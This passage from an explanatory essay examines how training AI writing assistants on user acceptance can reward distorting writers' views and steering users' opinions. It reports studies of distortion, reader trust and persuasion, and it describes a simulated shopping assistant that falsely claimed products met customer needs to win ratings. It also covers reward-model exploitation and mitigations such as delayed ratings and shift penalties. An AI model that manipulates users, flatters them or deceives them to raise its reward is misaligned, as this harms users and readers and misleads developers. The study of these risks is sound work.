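Telling the model to preserve the writer's position had no significant effect on the distortion, but reranking reduced it by 54.6 per cent, from 7.4 points to 3.4 on a 100-point scale. In reranking, the model produced several paragraphs from the writer's bullet points. One reward model predicted how extreme each would seem to readers, and another predicted how extreme the writer's own paragraph would have seemed. The software then chose the paragraph for which the two predictions were closest.

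Reranking reduced the distortion, but writers then preferred the AI paragraph to their own in 48.8 per cent of cases, down from 58.9. It also removed about a quarter of the gain in how clear and confident the writers seemed. Readers tend to see confident writers as more extreme, so making writers seem less extreme also makes them seem less confident. A developer who chose between the two versions by acceptance would keep the more distorting one. That would reward misrepresenting the writer in ways she likes overall, but the study doesn't show that her opinion changed.

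Using AI did change how much other people trusted the writers. In the fourth study, 802 readers each had 20 pence per round and could give some of it to the writer of a paragraph. The writer would receive three times that amount and could return a share, so a larger gift showed more trust. Readers gave 1.56 pence more to writers who had used AI. The difference was 2.49 pence for paragraphs in which the AI had distorted the writer most and 0.58 pence where it had done so least.

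In the fifth study, 7,996 readers rated their agreement with political proposals before and after reading a paragraph. AI paragraphs with high distortion shifted ratings 2.87 points more on a 100-point scale than human paragraphs did. AI paragraphs with low distortion did not shift ratings significantly more than human ones.

It is less certain that the distortion caused these differences. The researchers measured distortion across 20 qualities, including clarity, and the AI changed weak paragraphs more than strong ones. The most distorted AI paragraphs were therefore probably compared with weaker human writing, and some of their advantage may be that they were better written.

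Either way, these effects fall on people whom the acceptance log leaves out. A writer who agrees to sound more confident than she is can't consent for her readers. Nobody asks them, and training on her acceptance gives their interests no weight.

### How far the incentive reaches

People probably accept suggestions mostly because the suggestions help, especially with routine text and code. OpenAI still considers ratings useful, since a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong. Han and colleagues found that a ten-point increase in the share of responses a new user marked with a heart on the first day was associated with 8 per cent higher odds that the user would still be active in the second week. But returning is weak evidence of benefit, since people who have come to depend on a chatbot also return.

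The argument that training on acceptance rewards changing the user has three parts. The first is that suggestions can shift opinions, which experiments with slanted assistants show. The second is that a shift in opinion could lead to more acceptances. The 2023 social media experiment suggests this, because people accepted more from an assistant they agreed with, though the measure of their earlier opinions was flawed. The third is that training can discover and exploit such a shift, and the evidence for this comes only from simulations. No study has yet tested all three parts in the same group of real users.

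Another reply is that most training covers too short a span of conversation to reward steering the user. *CharacterFlywheel* (2026), which describes how Meta improved its social chatbots over 15 versions, supports this. The team trained each model on fixed fragments of conversation and rewarded only the next response, so the model got no credit for what the user did ten messages later. If only the first suggestion counts, the faithful assistant has the higher acceptance rate, 30 per cent to 25.

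However, the company can lengthen the horizon again when it chooses between versions. Meta gave each new chatbot to a random group of users and compared their activity over a week with that of people using the old one. A version that happened to make people keener over the week would look better, even if nobody had trained it to do so. In the invented example, a test of whole sessions would show acceptance rates of 39.5 per cent for the steering assistant and 30 per cent for the faithful one.

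The tests caught one bad version. The reward model scored its responses higher than the previous version's in 70.7 per cent of comparisons, but users' depth of engagement fell by 2.9 per cent. The team then capped this win rate at 65 per cent. The cap protects against a model that exploits errors in the reward model, but not against one that actually increases engagement by changing users.

A short horizon also doesn't prevent influence that is rewarded immediately, such as flattery. A longer horizon can discourage clickbait, because users eventually tire of it and the reward then falls. Carroll and colleagues conclude that no horizon is safe in general.

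### Alternatives to raw acceptance

One alternative is to record people's views before the assistant can affect them. The software could sometimes ask the writer for her next point, then reward the assistant for a suggestion that helps her make it. The steering assistant would lose its advantage, because making her more receptive to loneliness wouldn't change the point she had already recorded. But relying on this alone would penalise every good idea the writer hadn't thought of. Asking too often would also annoy users, and stating a view can commit people to it. It would be better to ask a small sample of users and compare their answers with the acceptance data.

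Another approach is to ask for ratings later. *RLHS* (Liang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) trained shopping assistants on ratings from simulated customers. The value of a purchase was −1 if it lacked what the customer needed. Otherwise, the value was higher the closer the price was to that of the cheapest suitable option. When customers rated the advice immediately, training raised their satisfaction, but the average value of their purchases fell below zero. One assistant falsely claimed that two televisions had the 8K resolution the customer wanted. When customers saw a simulated outcome of their purchase before rating the advice, both satisfaction and value rose. An online study with real participants also favoured the second method.

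Delay works here because the television either has 8K resolution or it doesn't. It should also help with the draft messages that Claude's users regretted sending. It is less useful for an essay about social media, because the writer may never come across anything that shows her the slant. If the assistant has changed her opinion, she will also judge the essay by her new opinion.

Comparison groups avoid relying on the user's judgement. A developer could give some randomly chosen users no suggestions for a while, then ask everyone the same questions. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (2026) uses a related design, comparing changes in belief among people who talk to a model with changes among people who read a static flip card. A study of writing assistants would benefit from both a group without suggestions and a flip-card group, since the flip card helps separate the effect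 of information from the effect of the assistant. These comparisons give averages for a whole version of the assistant, so they are better suited to deciding whether to release it than to rewarding single suggestions. The averages could still hide targeted steering unless the developer also looked at vulnerable groups separately.

Developers can also base the reward on more than one behaviour. *Optimizing Sparse Outcomes Through Dense Behavioral Signals via Value-Guided Preference Distillation* (2026) describes a model that predicts several user behaviours over several periods, so that a developer can count some in an output's favour and others against it. For example, the developer might reward an output when the user keeps a sentence from it, and penalise it if the user deletes that sentence the next day. This would penalise sentences that users come to regret, but would still reward those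 they keep because the output has lastingly changed their minds.

The most direct approach is to subtract a penalty for changing the user from the assistant's reward. In the invented example, the steering assistant gains 1.9 acceptances by raising the writer's acceptance rate by 20 points. A penalty of 0.1 acceptances per point would subtract 2, so the faithful assistant would score higher. The developer would have to estimate how the writer would have changed anyway and decide how heavily to penalise the difference. A simple penalty would also penalise an assistant for teaching her something true, unless she had asked for that kind of help and the developer exempted it.

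*Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems* (2022), an earlier paper by Carroll and three colleagues, tested such a penalty on simulated users. The ordinary system scored 7.49 and the penalised one 5.28 when each step was judged by the preferences users had at that moment. Under the users' initial preferences, the scores were −0.08 and 6.21 respectively. A company that measures only what its users accept now would therefore choose the ordinary system.
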